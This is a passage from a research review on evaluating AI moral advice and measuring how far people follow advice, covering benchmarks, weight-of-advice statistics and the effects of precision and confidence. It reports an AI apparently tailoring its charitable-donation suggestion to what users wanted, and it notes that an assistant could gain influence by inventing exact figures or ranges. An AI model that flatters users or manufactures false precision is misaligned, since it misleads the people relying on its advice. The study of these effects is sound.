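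| Model | Captured by its list | Score of its open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

On this evidence, the models can identify most of the considerations the philosophers had in mind. But the table also contains the main reason to doubt that capture measures moral skill. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Llama's open answers scored 18 points lower. Zhu and Lazar take the small models' results as a sign that these models also have the relevant moral knowledge, but the results would look much the same if capture mostly measured the length of a model's list.

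A list of twenty stock items, such as honesty, consent, harm to others, the law, long-term effects and the chance of a compromise, would match many criteria for almost any dilemma, and capture does not penalize irrelevant items. The grader also held lists to a looser standard. A list had to express the "underlying moral point" of a criterion, whereas an open answer had to fulfil the criterion as written.

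An evaluator could measure how much stock items contribute to a model's score by marking its list for one case against the criteria for another. If Llama's list for the unappealing meal captured 70% of the criteria for the care home, its 86.2% would no longer be impressive. Limiting every list to the ten most important items would also help, because the model would have to choose which items to include.

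Zhu and Lazar also found 5,748 considerations that were only in the models' lists and 2,542 that were only in the philosophers'. However, many of the models' extra items were about how to present an answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or framing the dilemma in a balanced way. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not count as moral considerations.

Their criticism of the rubrics is stronger. MoReBench told its experts that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include and shouldn't depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes. They rewrote 44% of the criteria for breaking this rule. Many of the originals required too much at once, for example that a solution be both "suitable and humane". With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose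 from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of that rise comes from correcting a real fault. But easier criteria raise scores whether or not the old ones were unfair, and two of the models whose scores rose had chosen the changes. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, higher than Claude Sonnet 4 (84.2) and less than three points below the best model. Either tiny models are nearly as good at moral reasoning as the largest ones, or the new criteria are too lenient to show the difference. The 30 cases with good, middling and poor reasoning could help settle this, since a useful rubric should still score the good reasoning above the poor.

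Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the original scores understate what models know about moral problems. They don't show that models weigh considerations well, and they say that rubrics of this kind can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it. What a model tells the man with the ageing mother also matters more to him than what it could have listed. Scores depend heavily on which text is used. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the worst models when the grader marked its thinking traces, but it had the highest score of the 13 when Zhu and Lazar used its open answers.

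### Reasoning from values to cases

Another way to score reasoning is to take a value as given and check how the model applies it. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, AMAeval, that tests this in two steps. In one case, a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. The model first turns an abstract value into a rule for the situation, so "sanctity" becomes "uphold the sanctity of life". It then works out whether a particular action, such as helping the patient to die, follows or breaks the rule.

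Scoring the steps in an argument is attractive because people can agree on whether a step is sound without sharing the value behind it. For example, someone who supports assisted dying can still accept that it breaks a rule about the sanctity of life.

Galatolo and colleagues tested 18 open models on judging reasoning written by GPT-4o models and on writing their own. Human annotators marked the GPT-4o reasoning, and a small model trained on their marks graded what the 18 models wrote. Qwen 2.5 32B did best overall, with 62 out of 100. When the models wrote their own reasoning, all but one did better at applying a rule than at deriving one from a value. Gemma 3 12B, for example, got 98% for applying rules and 80% for deriving them. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the grader agreed with the human marks only about three-quarters of the time. The models are also old, and the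 researchers deliberately left out reasoning models.

A bigger limitation is that AMAeval tests models on one value at a time. Lucas's difficulty is that sanctity and compassion conflict, and a model could handle each correctly without offering useful advice about which should take priority.

### Finding the relevant facts

All of these tests give the model a description in which nearly every detail matters, whereas real requests mix relevant details with irrelevant ones. The man might mention the promise somewhere among remarks about his mother's cat, the traffic on the way to her house and a row about Christmas. Picking out what matters morally is often called moral sensitivity.

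In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, lay people compared answers from six models with answers by other lay people to 12 published dilemmas. The models did at least as well as the lay people on every measure. The second experiment used 12 new cases with fewer morally loaded words and with irrelevant details mixed in. Three of the six models did worse than lay people at identifying what mattered in these cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its result implies that raters would prefer its answer to the lay person's about 41% of the time.

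The comparison somewhat favoured the humans, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. It also used lay opinion as the standard. The raters judged professional philosophers to be no better than lay people, which could mean that philosophers have no special skill at answering such cases or that the raters couldn't recognise it.

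Newer models seem to do better. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 generated cases (MORPH-1K). They then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories and asked again. They scored each new list by how similar in meaning it was to the list for the original case, not by whether it was right. On a scale where identical lists score 1, average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86 for every model, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases.

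This is encouraging, but an average can stay high even when the most important feature is lost. Suppose a model lists eight features for the care home, and each has a match in the second list, made after the cat and the traffic are added, with a similarity of 0.86. If the promise then drops out of the second list and its closest match scores only 0.61, the average falls only to 0.83, even though the man could get very different advice.

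### Checking consistency

MORPH-1K, for example, scores consistency, which evaluators can do without knowing the right answer. If an assistant's verdict changes when the evaluator swaps the order of two options, something is wrong whichever verdict is correct.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of moral violations, such as an act of disloyalty and an act of physical harm, and asked which was worse. They used the choices to work out whether each model had a ranking. A model has no ranking if it rates A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

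In 36 of 60 sets of choices, the models' preferences fitted a single ranking, though usually a weak one. Reversing the order within each pair changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons (87%). That figure slightly overstates the problem, because even a swap between two neighbouring values counted as a change. But some changes were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with the same result in three of six comparisons.

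When the researchers averaged all of a model's choices, four of the five models appeared to have a sensible ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of those four, the ranking didn't match any of the individual sets of choices behind it. An evaluator who reports only averages could credit an assistant with stable values that no user would encounter. The models had to choose without reasoning first, so they might be more consistent in normal use.

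An assistant can easily be consistent without giving good advice. One that answers every dilemma with "consider everyone's feelings and be honest" is perfectly consistent, and MORPH-1K acknowledges this problem with generic answers. Consistency scores therefore need a companion test that changes a morally important fact and checks whether the advice changes as it should. For instance, if the mother has asked to move, an assistant fails if it still treats the promise as a strong reason against the move.

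It can also be hard to say which details are irrelevant. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) altered dilemmas about breaking a moral rule by either spelling out the benefits of breaking it, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Family ties had the largest effect on the 132 people surveyed, while most models responded more to the benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original cases didn't reliably shift the way people did.

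Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it should matter that the person in danger is your own child, so an evaluator who marks a model down for treating family differently is taking a side. Consistency tests are meant to avoid such disagreements. They do so when they vary the order of the options or add a story about a bad smell, but not when they vary family ties or suffering, because people disagree about whether those should change the answer.

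### Helping people decide by their own values

Perhaps the user's values, rather than the evaluator's, should decide the score. Galatolo and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu in which users tell an assistant their moral principles and it recommends what best fits those principles. Under this standard, two people with the same problem could get opposite advice, and both answers could be good.

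The closest existing test is a separate part of MoReBench, with 150 cases in which the model must reason within a named moral theory. Models averaged 65.9% for Kantian ethics (based on duties), 64.8% for utilitarianism (based on total welfare) and 58.0% for virtue ethics (based on what a person of good character would do). These scores show some ability to reason from someone else's values, but very few people who ask for advice have a moral theory in mind. The man with the ageing mother, for example, is thinking about a promise and his tired sister, and feels that he is about to do something wrong.

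The best objection to this standard is that it can turn the assistant into an echo chamber. If the user says that family always comes first, and the assistant shows him how to put family first, he may never notice that his sister is family too. Some users will also have cruel principles. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that there must be limits, but Galatolo and colleagues note that deciding where to set them is itself a moral judgment.

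The word "considered" is meant to help with the echo chamber problem. A person's considered values are roughly those they would still hold after learning the facts and hearing the best reasons on the other side. The philosophers Lara and Deckers propose a "Socratic" assistant that gives users the relevant considerations and discusses them with users, but leaves the decision to them.

An evaluator could test for this with invented users. Two could describe the same care-home problem, one caring most about keeping promises and the other about sharing burdens fairly. The advice could reasonably differ, but it should give both users the same facts and tell each about the consideration they had neglected. The assistant should push back to some extent on a third user, who wants his mother out of her house so that he can sell it. The evaluator could also ask real users, after they get advice, for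 the best argument against what they decided. If they can't give one, the assistant probably just agreed with them and didn't help them think through the decision.

### Which of these tests are about advice?

Most of these studies test only the model's own reasoning. Wasson and colleagues had models choose between options, as did Sauter and Schirmer. MORPH-1K collects lists of features, and AMAeval marks single steps of an argument. The lists in Zhu and Lazar's study are even less like anything a user would read. *Discerning What Matters* comes closer because people compared whole answers, but the raters had no decision of their own to make.

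MoReBench includes hundreds of cases in which someone wants advice. An evaluator can use these to test advice by scoring the final answers and ignoring the thinking traces. This still tests only a single reply. The user can't answer a question or object, and nobody finds out whether the reply helped.

Testing a model's stated values is a poor substitute for looking at its advice. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave models a standard questionnaire about moral values, then asked them for advice on realistic problems, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager. Across 16 models, questionnaire scores had a weak or negative correlation with the values the advice supported. A model that rated respect for authority highly, for example, wasn't much more likely to advise people to defer to it. The researchers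 used GPT-4o to judge which value each piece of advice favoured, so their results don't show whether the advice was good.

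## Measuring how far people follow advice

Good advice helps only the people who act on it, so an evaluator needs to measure uptake as well as quality. Psychologists used numerical estimates to measure uptake long before chatbots existed, and many studies of AI advice have adopted their method.

### The judge-advisor experiment

In a judge-advisor experiment, the "judge" has to answer a question, and the "advisor", a person or machine, offers an opinion. The judge first makes an estimate alone, then sees the advisor's estimate and gives a final answer, which can be the same as the first. Some experimenters pay for accuracy to encourage people to try.

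Suppose a man expects a plumber to charge £200 for a repair. An assistant estimates £300, and he settles on £240. His weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that he moved:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first) = (240 − 200) ÷ (300 − 200) = 0.4

A weight of 0 means that he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that he adopted it completely.

The formula leaves out the true answer, so it can't show whether the advice helped. If the plumber charges £280, the man's weight of 0.4 has cut his error from £80 to £40. If the plumber charges £210, the same weight has raised his error from £10 to £30. A different measure, the follow gap, compares how often people follow right and wrong advice, to show whether they follow it when they should.

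Without the first estimate, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the assistant had moved the man up from £200 or had no effect on him. But asking for it makes the experiment less realistic. Many people go to an assistant before they have a figure in mind, and someone who has just committed to £200 may be more reluctant to change it.

### How much weight advice deserves

A weight of 0.4 on advice may be too low or too high, depending on whether the adviser or the person advised is more accurate. Yaniv (2012) treats an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. When two people average their estimates, their random errors partly cancel, but any bias they share remains. The best weight is 0.5 if both people are unbiased and equally accurate and their errors are independent.

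If the judge and adviser aren't equally accurate, the best weight changes. If the judge's typical (root-mean-square) error is J and the adviser's is A, a final estimate that gives the advice a weight of w has a typical error of √((1 − w)²J² + w²A²). This is smallest when w = J² ÷ (J² + A²). The table applies this to a judge whose typical error is £20.

| Weight of advice | Final error if the adviser's is also £20 | Final error if the adviser's is £10 |
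|---|---|---|
| 0 | £20.0 | £20.0 |
| 0.39 | £14.5 | £12.8 |
| 0.5 | £14.1 | £11.2 |
| 0.8 | £16.5 | £8.9 |
| 1 | £20.0 | £10.0 |

Equal weighting is therefore the wrong benchmark for an adviser known to be better. In the last column the best weight is 0.8, and a judge who weights both opinions equally does worse than one who copies the advice. According to *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, averaging is consistently very effective in formal models, but relying on the best judge or a few of the best usually works better if there is enough data to identify them. An evaluator may well have such data for an AI assistant from tests on similar questions, though the man waiting for the plumber probably doesn't.

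The table also assumes independent errors. If the man got his £200 from the same website that the assistant used, averaging the two figures would do little to improve his estimate.

### What people do on average

People tend to give advice less weight than their own opinion, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. One explanation is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) combined 346 results from 129 data sets, covering 17,296 people, and found an average weight of 0.39. The true average may be slightly lower, because studies finding low weights appeared less likely to be published.

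People aren't necessarily being unreasonable when they give advice an average weight of 0.39. If the adviser is as accurate as they are, their typical error is only slightly larger than with a weight of 0.5 (£14.5 against £14.1 in the table). A weight of 0.39 would be exactly right for an adviser whose typical error was 25% larger than their own. Discounting advice reduces accuracy more when the adviser is much better, which may be increasingly common with AI.

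People gave advice more weight when the experimenters described the adviser more favourably. The average weight was 0.32 for advisers presented as poor, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.48 for those presented as good. With a neutral description, people gave advice a weight of 0.55 on subjective or uncertain questions, such as forecasting a share price, and 0.35 on objective ones, such as the distance between two cities. Most personal decisions are uncertain, so 0.55 may be the better estimate for them. However, participants in these experiments gave numerical answers, and in most of the experiments they never met the adviser.

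Bailey and colleagues conclude that only the adviser's perceived accuracy, not actual accuracy, independently affected how much weight people gave advice. Their evidence against an independent effect of actual accuracy is weak. They could code actual accuracy for only 35% of the results, so they left it out of the joint model, which was meant to separate the influences. When they tested actual accuracy by itself, it did predict the weight people gave advice. This analysis doesn't show whether it would still have done so after accounting for how the experimenters described the adviser.

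### Faults in the measure

The formula becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the assistant had said £202 and the man had moved to £210, his weight of advice would be 10 ÷ 2 = 5. If he had moved down to £195, it would be −2.5. If the assistant had also said £200, the formula would divide by zero. Researchers often drop cases where the gap between the advice and the first estimate is small, or force every result to lie between 0 and 1.

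Dropping these cases can hide a real effect of advice. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. Close advice often left their estimate unchanged, but it increased their confidence the most. If the man hears "£205" and stays at £200, his weight of advice is zero, yet he may now feel sure enough to book the plumber. Asking people how confident they are before and after the advice would reveal this.

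Forcing results to lie between 0 and 1 hides people who move away from the advice. If one person moves 0.4 of the way towards it and another moves 0.4 of the way in the opposite direction, the average is 0, but setting the negative value to zero raises the average to 0.2. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that this biases results towards finding that people follow advice. They don't consider it a large problem, because most final estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice.

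A more serious fault is that an average can hide very different behaviour. The average would be 0.39 if everyone moved 39% of the way towards the advice, or if 39 people in 100 copied it and 61 ignored it. Suppose an assistant recommends ten times the correct dose of a medicine to people who had planned to take the correct dose. In the first case, everyone takes about four and a half times the correct dose. In the second, 61 people in 100 take the correct dose and 39 take the full overdose.

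Real data often show a mixture of all-or-nothing responses and compromises. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three earlier studies and found three peaks in the data from each, for people who ignored the advice, copied it or ended up in between. He proposed a "dual-hurdle" model, in which people first choose whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move.

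Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this kind of model to over 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But studies and individuals varied a lot, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. An evaluator should therefore report how often people declined, compromised on and fully adopted advice, along with the average weight they gave it when they compromised.

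The averaging method can change which adviser ranks first. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, by Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), 69 people on a university course played the role of city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. They saw preset figures that supposedly came from a city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When the researchers averaged the weight each person gave the advice, the human expert ranked first (0.44), followed by the personal assistant (0.41) and the city's system (0.38). When they fitted a single weight to everyone's answers at once, the city's system ranked first (0.65) and the other two tied at 0.55.

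The second method gives a case more influence the further the advice is from the first estimate. Suppose someone moves £1 towards advice that is £10 away, then £70 towards advice that is £100 away. The two weights are 0.1 and 0.7, so the plain average is 0.4. The second method multiplies each weight by the square of its gap, which gives (0.1 × 10² + 0.7 × 100²) ÷ (10² + 100²), or 0.69. In the city study, the differences between advisers were well within the range expected from chance under either method, but a researcher who reported only one method could easily have concluded that one adviser was followed more than the others.

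### Choices, plans and actions

Weight of advice requires numerical answers, so it doesn't work for advice on whether to resign or forgive a sister. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes two common measures for choices. Agreement is how often the final choice matches the advice, but this includes people who would have made the same choice anyway. The switch rate avoids this by counting how often people change from their first choice to the recommended one.

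Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, measured how often people switched to the option an AI recommended. The 455 participants worked through eight personal finance problems, such as choosing a credit card, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the explanations that came with the advice. In the last two problems, the AI always recommended a good option that the person had not picked. Among people who had received advice on every problem, those who rated their own financial skill highly switched 38.2% of the time, and the rest switched 73.4% of the time.

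Other participants had learned at the start that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and it had given no advice on two of the earlier problems. The self-rated experts in this group switched more often, 53.3% of the time. The others switched 68.1% of the time, a drop small enough to be due to chance. A switch rate therefore depends partly on the users and their earlier experience with the assistant, so evaluators should be careful about comparing rates from different groups.

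Switching isn't always an improvement, either. Each problem had two good options, and moving from one to the other counted as uptake even though the person gained nothing.

Researchers can also measure influence by giving similar groups opposite advice, without first asking participants what they would choose. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) did this in May 2023 with 1,269 people, asking whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants read advice that ChatGPT had given shortly after its release, arguing either for or against pushing the stranger. Of those who read an argument for pushing, 70% judged pushing to be right, compared with 27% of those who read an argument against.

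Giving only the recommendation, without arguments, made no reliable difference (77% and 23%). Nobody in the experiment judged the case without advice, so the gap shows the combined effect of the two recommendations but not how much each contributed. People readily followed ChatGPT whichever of two contradictory recommendations it gave, so how often people follow advice is a poor measure of its quality.

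For decisions in people's own lives, the easiest measure is to ask people what they intend to do, but they may not follow through. For example, a woman with a bad manager might say after talking to an assistant that she will look for another job before resigning, and mean it, but still resign that Friday without having looked.

Asking people later whether they followed the advice comes closer to measuring what they did, and in the UK AI Security Institute trial about three-quarters said they had followed it. But someone who already planned to do what the assistant recommended can truthfully say they followed the advice. People may also misremember, or give the answer they think the researchers want. A better method would be to ask people before the conversation what they plan to do, ask them afterwards what they did, and compare both answers with the transcript.

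Observed behaviour is the most convincing measure, but it can be hard to interpret. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports an experiment in which people divided a real £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those advised by the AI did not give reliably more or less than those advised by a human.

When advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for humans, so donations could have been nearly the same in both groups even if everyone had followed the advice exactly. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignored the AI. To measure uptake here, an evaluator would have to compare each person's change of mind with the amount their own adviser suggested.

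A weight of advice calculated only when the advice is on the screen does not show whether people obtain the advice at all. In some rounds of the city experiment, participants had to type a code to see the personal assistant's figure. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters, but in only 19.6% when it had ten characters and they had eight seconds to type it. Of the 69 participants, 20 did not obtain it in any of these ten rounds. The harder codes always came later, so tiredness may explain some of the drop.

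If the person writes something, such as a plan, an evaluator can measure how much of the assistant's text ends up in it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 25% of the plans people submitted after receiving AI advice were more than 80% similar to the AI's output, compared with 1% of the plans submitted without AI advice.

Any two texts about the same problem will share some words and ideas, so *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) compared the advice each participant wrote with the AI messages from their own conversation and with those from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Participants' advice was closer to the messages from their own conversations, which is much better evidence of influence than raw similarity. This comparison still can't show whether participants accepted the assistant's conclusion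 because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a user may agree with an argument and still reject the recommendation.

### How much weight people give to AI advice

*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) is an early study of how far people follow ChatGPT-style advice. In it, 118 Berkeley students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions with advice from GPT-3.5, which the survey randomly attributed to either an "AI chatbot" or an "expert". Before and after seeing the advice, students divided 100% of their confidence among four options. The weight of advice was the share of their initial doubt about the recommended option that the advice removed. For example, going from 40% to 70% confidence removes 30 of the 60 points of doubt, a weight of 0.5.

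The average weight was 0.367, close to the 0.39 in the meta-analysis. Zhang set the weight to zero in the 5.87% of cases where students moved away from the advice. Describing the adviser as a chatbot made no reliable difference, but the study would have needed about four times as many people to detect an effect of the size it observed.

The best constant weight for the students would have been 0.61, but their average was 0.367, so on average they trusted the advice too little. They lost more by giving some advice no weight and other advice too much, and by dividing the rest of their confidence badly. They scored 0.673 on a penalty for misplaced confidence, where lower is better. Applying their own average weight to every question would have reduced this to 0.588, and raising that weight to 0.61 would have reduced it only to 0.556.

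More recent studies also suggest that people give advice about the same weight whether they think it comes from an AI or a human. In the city experiment, the person-by-person averages for the two AI advisers (0.38 and 0.41) did not reliably differ from the average for the human expert (0.44). Krügel and colleagues told some participants that ChatGPT's answers came from a "moral advisor". The gap between opposite recommendations was 57 points with this description and 43 with ChatGPT named as the source, but there was no reliable difference for either recommendation by itself. The named source could still have a modest effect. These results are also weak evidence about current models, because the moral advice came from a 2022 chatbot and the city forecasts did not come from a model.

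Weight of advice is also harder to apply to conversations, because it assumes that the advice stays fixed while the person's answer changes. In the donation experiment, GPT-5.5 gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts when researchers put the decision to it directly. In conversation with participants, it suggested giving only £36.70 on average, apparently because it adapted to what they wanted.

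Suppose a woman says she is thinking of giving £20, the model suggests £30, and she gives £30. Her weight of advice is 1, which makes it look as if she fully followed the advice. But the model would have suggested £97 if she hadn't given her opinion, so its recommendation moved £67 and she moved £10. An evaluator can check for this by asking the model the same question without the user's opinion and comparing the two recommendations.

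## How confidence and specificity change what people follow

Suppose two assistants tell a homeowner that a new boiler will cost about £3,000, and she gives one answer more weight. The advice is equally good, so the difference probably comes from how each assistant worded it. An evaluator who doesn't know how large such effects are could easily mistake persuasive wording for good advice.

### What "specific" and "confident" can mean

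Advice can be specific because it gives exact numbers ("£2,985" instead of "about £3,000"), lists concrete steps ("get three quotes, then ask each fitter what the guarantee covers"), or fits the person's situation ("you have one bathroom, so a small boiler will do"). An answer can do any of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

An adviser can express confidence as a number ("I'm 90% sure") or through wording ("definitely", "I'm not sure, but"). Readers can also infer it from how detailed the advice is.

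People disagree about what a confidence percentage means, even though it looks like the clearest way to express confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

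Words and numbers meant to convey the same thing can also have different effects. Strueder and Windschitl's *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* describes earlier research in which people who heard two verbal forecasts, such as "rather likely", often reached a more extreme judgment than either adviser. This happened less with numbers. Someone who asks two assistants whether the boiler will survive the winter might therefore be more confident that it will if both say "rather likely" than if both say "70%".

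### Exact numbers and detailed plans

People tend to take exact numbers as a sign of confidence. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer showed participants other people's answers to geography questions, some with two decimal places (20.85 miles) and some rounded (21 miles). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, participants thought the people who gave more digits were more confident. In a second experiment, based on the television show *The Price Is Right*, participants preferred advisers who had suggested prices like $63 over those who had suggested $60. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* adds that participants were choosing advisers for later rounds, so an exact figure can give an adviser influence over later questions too.

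Schultze and Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, tested whether precision changes how much weight people give to the advice itself. In a preregistered experiment with 195 participants, they compared the prediction that more precision would always help with the prediction that too much would backfire. People gave more weight to more precise advice, although not every increase in precision made a difference.

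Participants who thought the advice was better gave it more weight, and this perceived quality statistically accounted for the effect of precision. That fits the idea that people treat precision as a sign of quality. It is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers varied only the precision, so something else that precision changed could have affected both perceived quality and the weight participants gave the advice.

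The effect of precision can be large. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 112 people to guess what a shop pays for a DVD drive that it sells for either $30 or $29.75. On average, people who saw $30 guessed $8.20 below the price, while those who saw $29.75 guessed only $4.70 below it. The difference between the two gaps was 0.82 standard deviations, but this is a rough estimate because each group had only about 28 people.

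When the price supposedly came from a computer program that had averaged prices from several shops, the effect almost vanished (0.1 standard deviations). Zhang and Schwarz argue that this is because people expect a human speaker to be only as exact as is justified and useful, but don't think of a program as choosing how exact to be. In another experiment, they gave a basketball player's shooting percentage as either 50.2% or 50%. The extra digit affected guesses about a player ranked three places lower, but not guesses about one ranked 103 places lower, for whom it was irrelevant.

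It's unclear whether people would treat an AI assistant more like the shop or the program. An assistant is a program, but it writes as a person would, and a figure as exact as "£2,985" may suggest that it has seen real quotes. An evaluator should test this with the assistant in question rather than assume that results from human advisers carry over.

When a human adviser gives an estimate, its precision is a somewhat useful sign of its accuracy. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision gave information about accuracy or confidence beyond how sure people said they were. This link can't be assumed to hold for language models.

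Detailed steps can make it harder to notice that something is missing. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, researchers asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and gave them a ChatGPT plan with a key step removed. People who relied on the ChatGPT plan wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check it thoroughly and missed important information. Participants chose how much to rely on it, so some of the difference may be because less careful people relied on it more.

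More concrete or personal advice does not always have more influence. In the UK AI Security Institute trial, prompting the assistant to give more actionable advice did not change whether people followed it, and personalisation had only a small effect.

### Confident advisers

People tend to assume that a more confident adviser knows more, a habit Price and Stone called the "confidence heuristic". The assumption is often reasonable. In experiments by Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), pairs of people had to agree on an answer. The member with stronger evidence typically suggested one first, which may be what persuaded the other.

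Tenney and colleagues found that confidence can backfire. Their participants read about eyewitnesses, and a mistake damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than a hesitant one's. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the findings differed because Tenney's participants could easily see who had been wrong.

To test this, they had 377 people, mostly students, guess the weights of five strangers from photographs. For each photograph, an adviser suggested a ten-pound range and said it was either about 95% or about 30% confident. Some advisers were always right and others always wrong. After each photograph, some participants learned how accurate the adviser had been, some did not, and some could give up a ticket in a $100 lottery to find out. The table shows the average weight of advice.

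| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. With free feedback, people gave accurate advisers a weight of 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53. Without feedback, the weights were almost the same (0.77 and 0.79). These weights are probably somewhat too high, because Sah and colleagues counted any movement as persuasion, even movement away from the advice.

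Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When feedback cost a ticket, 35% of those with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. An assistant that sounds sure could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing and make people less likely to find out that it is wrong.

Feedback seems to matter at least as much with AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions, then discuss five of them with a chatbot instructed to defend a particular answer. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ reliably. The researchers replicated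 the finding about feedback but didn't test the effect of confidence, because they didn't vary how confident the chatbot sounded.

Warren and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of a chatbot's confidence. They showed 5,151 people an answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, either with no label or with one of several labels for confidence or sources. The labels had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Sah and colleagues found the same pattern with free feedback, but Warren's team measured people's opinions, not whether they would follow the advice.

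Most personal decisions are like the condition with no feedback, since people rarely find out soon whether the advice was good.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that whether advisers lose influence by admitting uncertainty depends on what the uncertainty is about. In 11 studies with 4,806 people, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mind advisers who gave a range or a probability, or said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, that people disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably".

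An adviser who says "There's a 70% chance that your boiler will last the winter" sounds well informed about an uncertain outcome. One who says "I'm not sure, but I think it will last" sounds poorly informed, even if both have the same evidence.

Adding a range to a forecast can even make it more persuasive. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 experiments in which 17,615 people forecast sports results, deaths from COVID-19 or other people's survey answers. Everyone saw an adviser's best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Half or more of the participants in each experiment also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. Adding the interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own. It had a positive effect in 11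 of the 12 experiments, and the effect was statistically reliable in seven.

Gaertig and Simmons gave the interval alongside the best guess, so people still had an exact figure, as well as a sign that the adviser had considered how far off it might be. Their result is therefore compatible with the finding that exact numbers are persuasive. An adviser who gave only the range might have had less influence.

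An interval also makes bad advice more persuasive. In one experiment, the advice was random and worse than participants' own forecasts, yet adding an interval raised the share who chose it from 31.1% to 35.4%. The stated level of confidence made almost no difference. In the survey experiment, people chose the adviser's guess 34.8% of the time when it had no interval, 40.6% with a 75% interval and 40.8% with a 95% interval. An assistant could therefore gain influence by inventing a range, just as it could by inventing an exact figure.

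All these results make sense if people are trying to judge how much the adviser knows. Exact figures, a confident tone and a sensible range suggest knowledge, while "I'm not sure" suggests a lack of it. People rely on these signs less when they can see whether the adviser is right.

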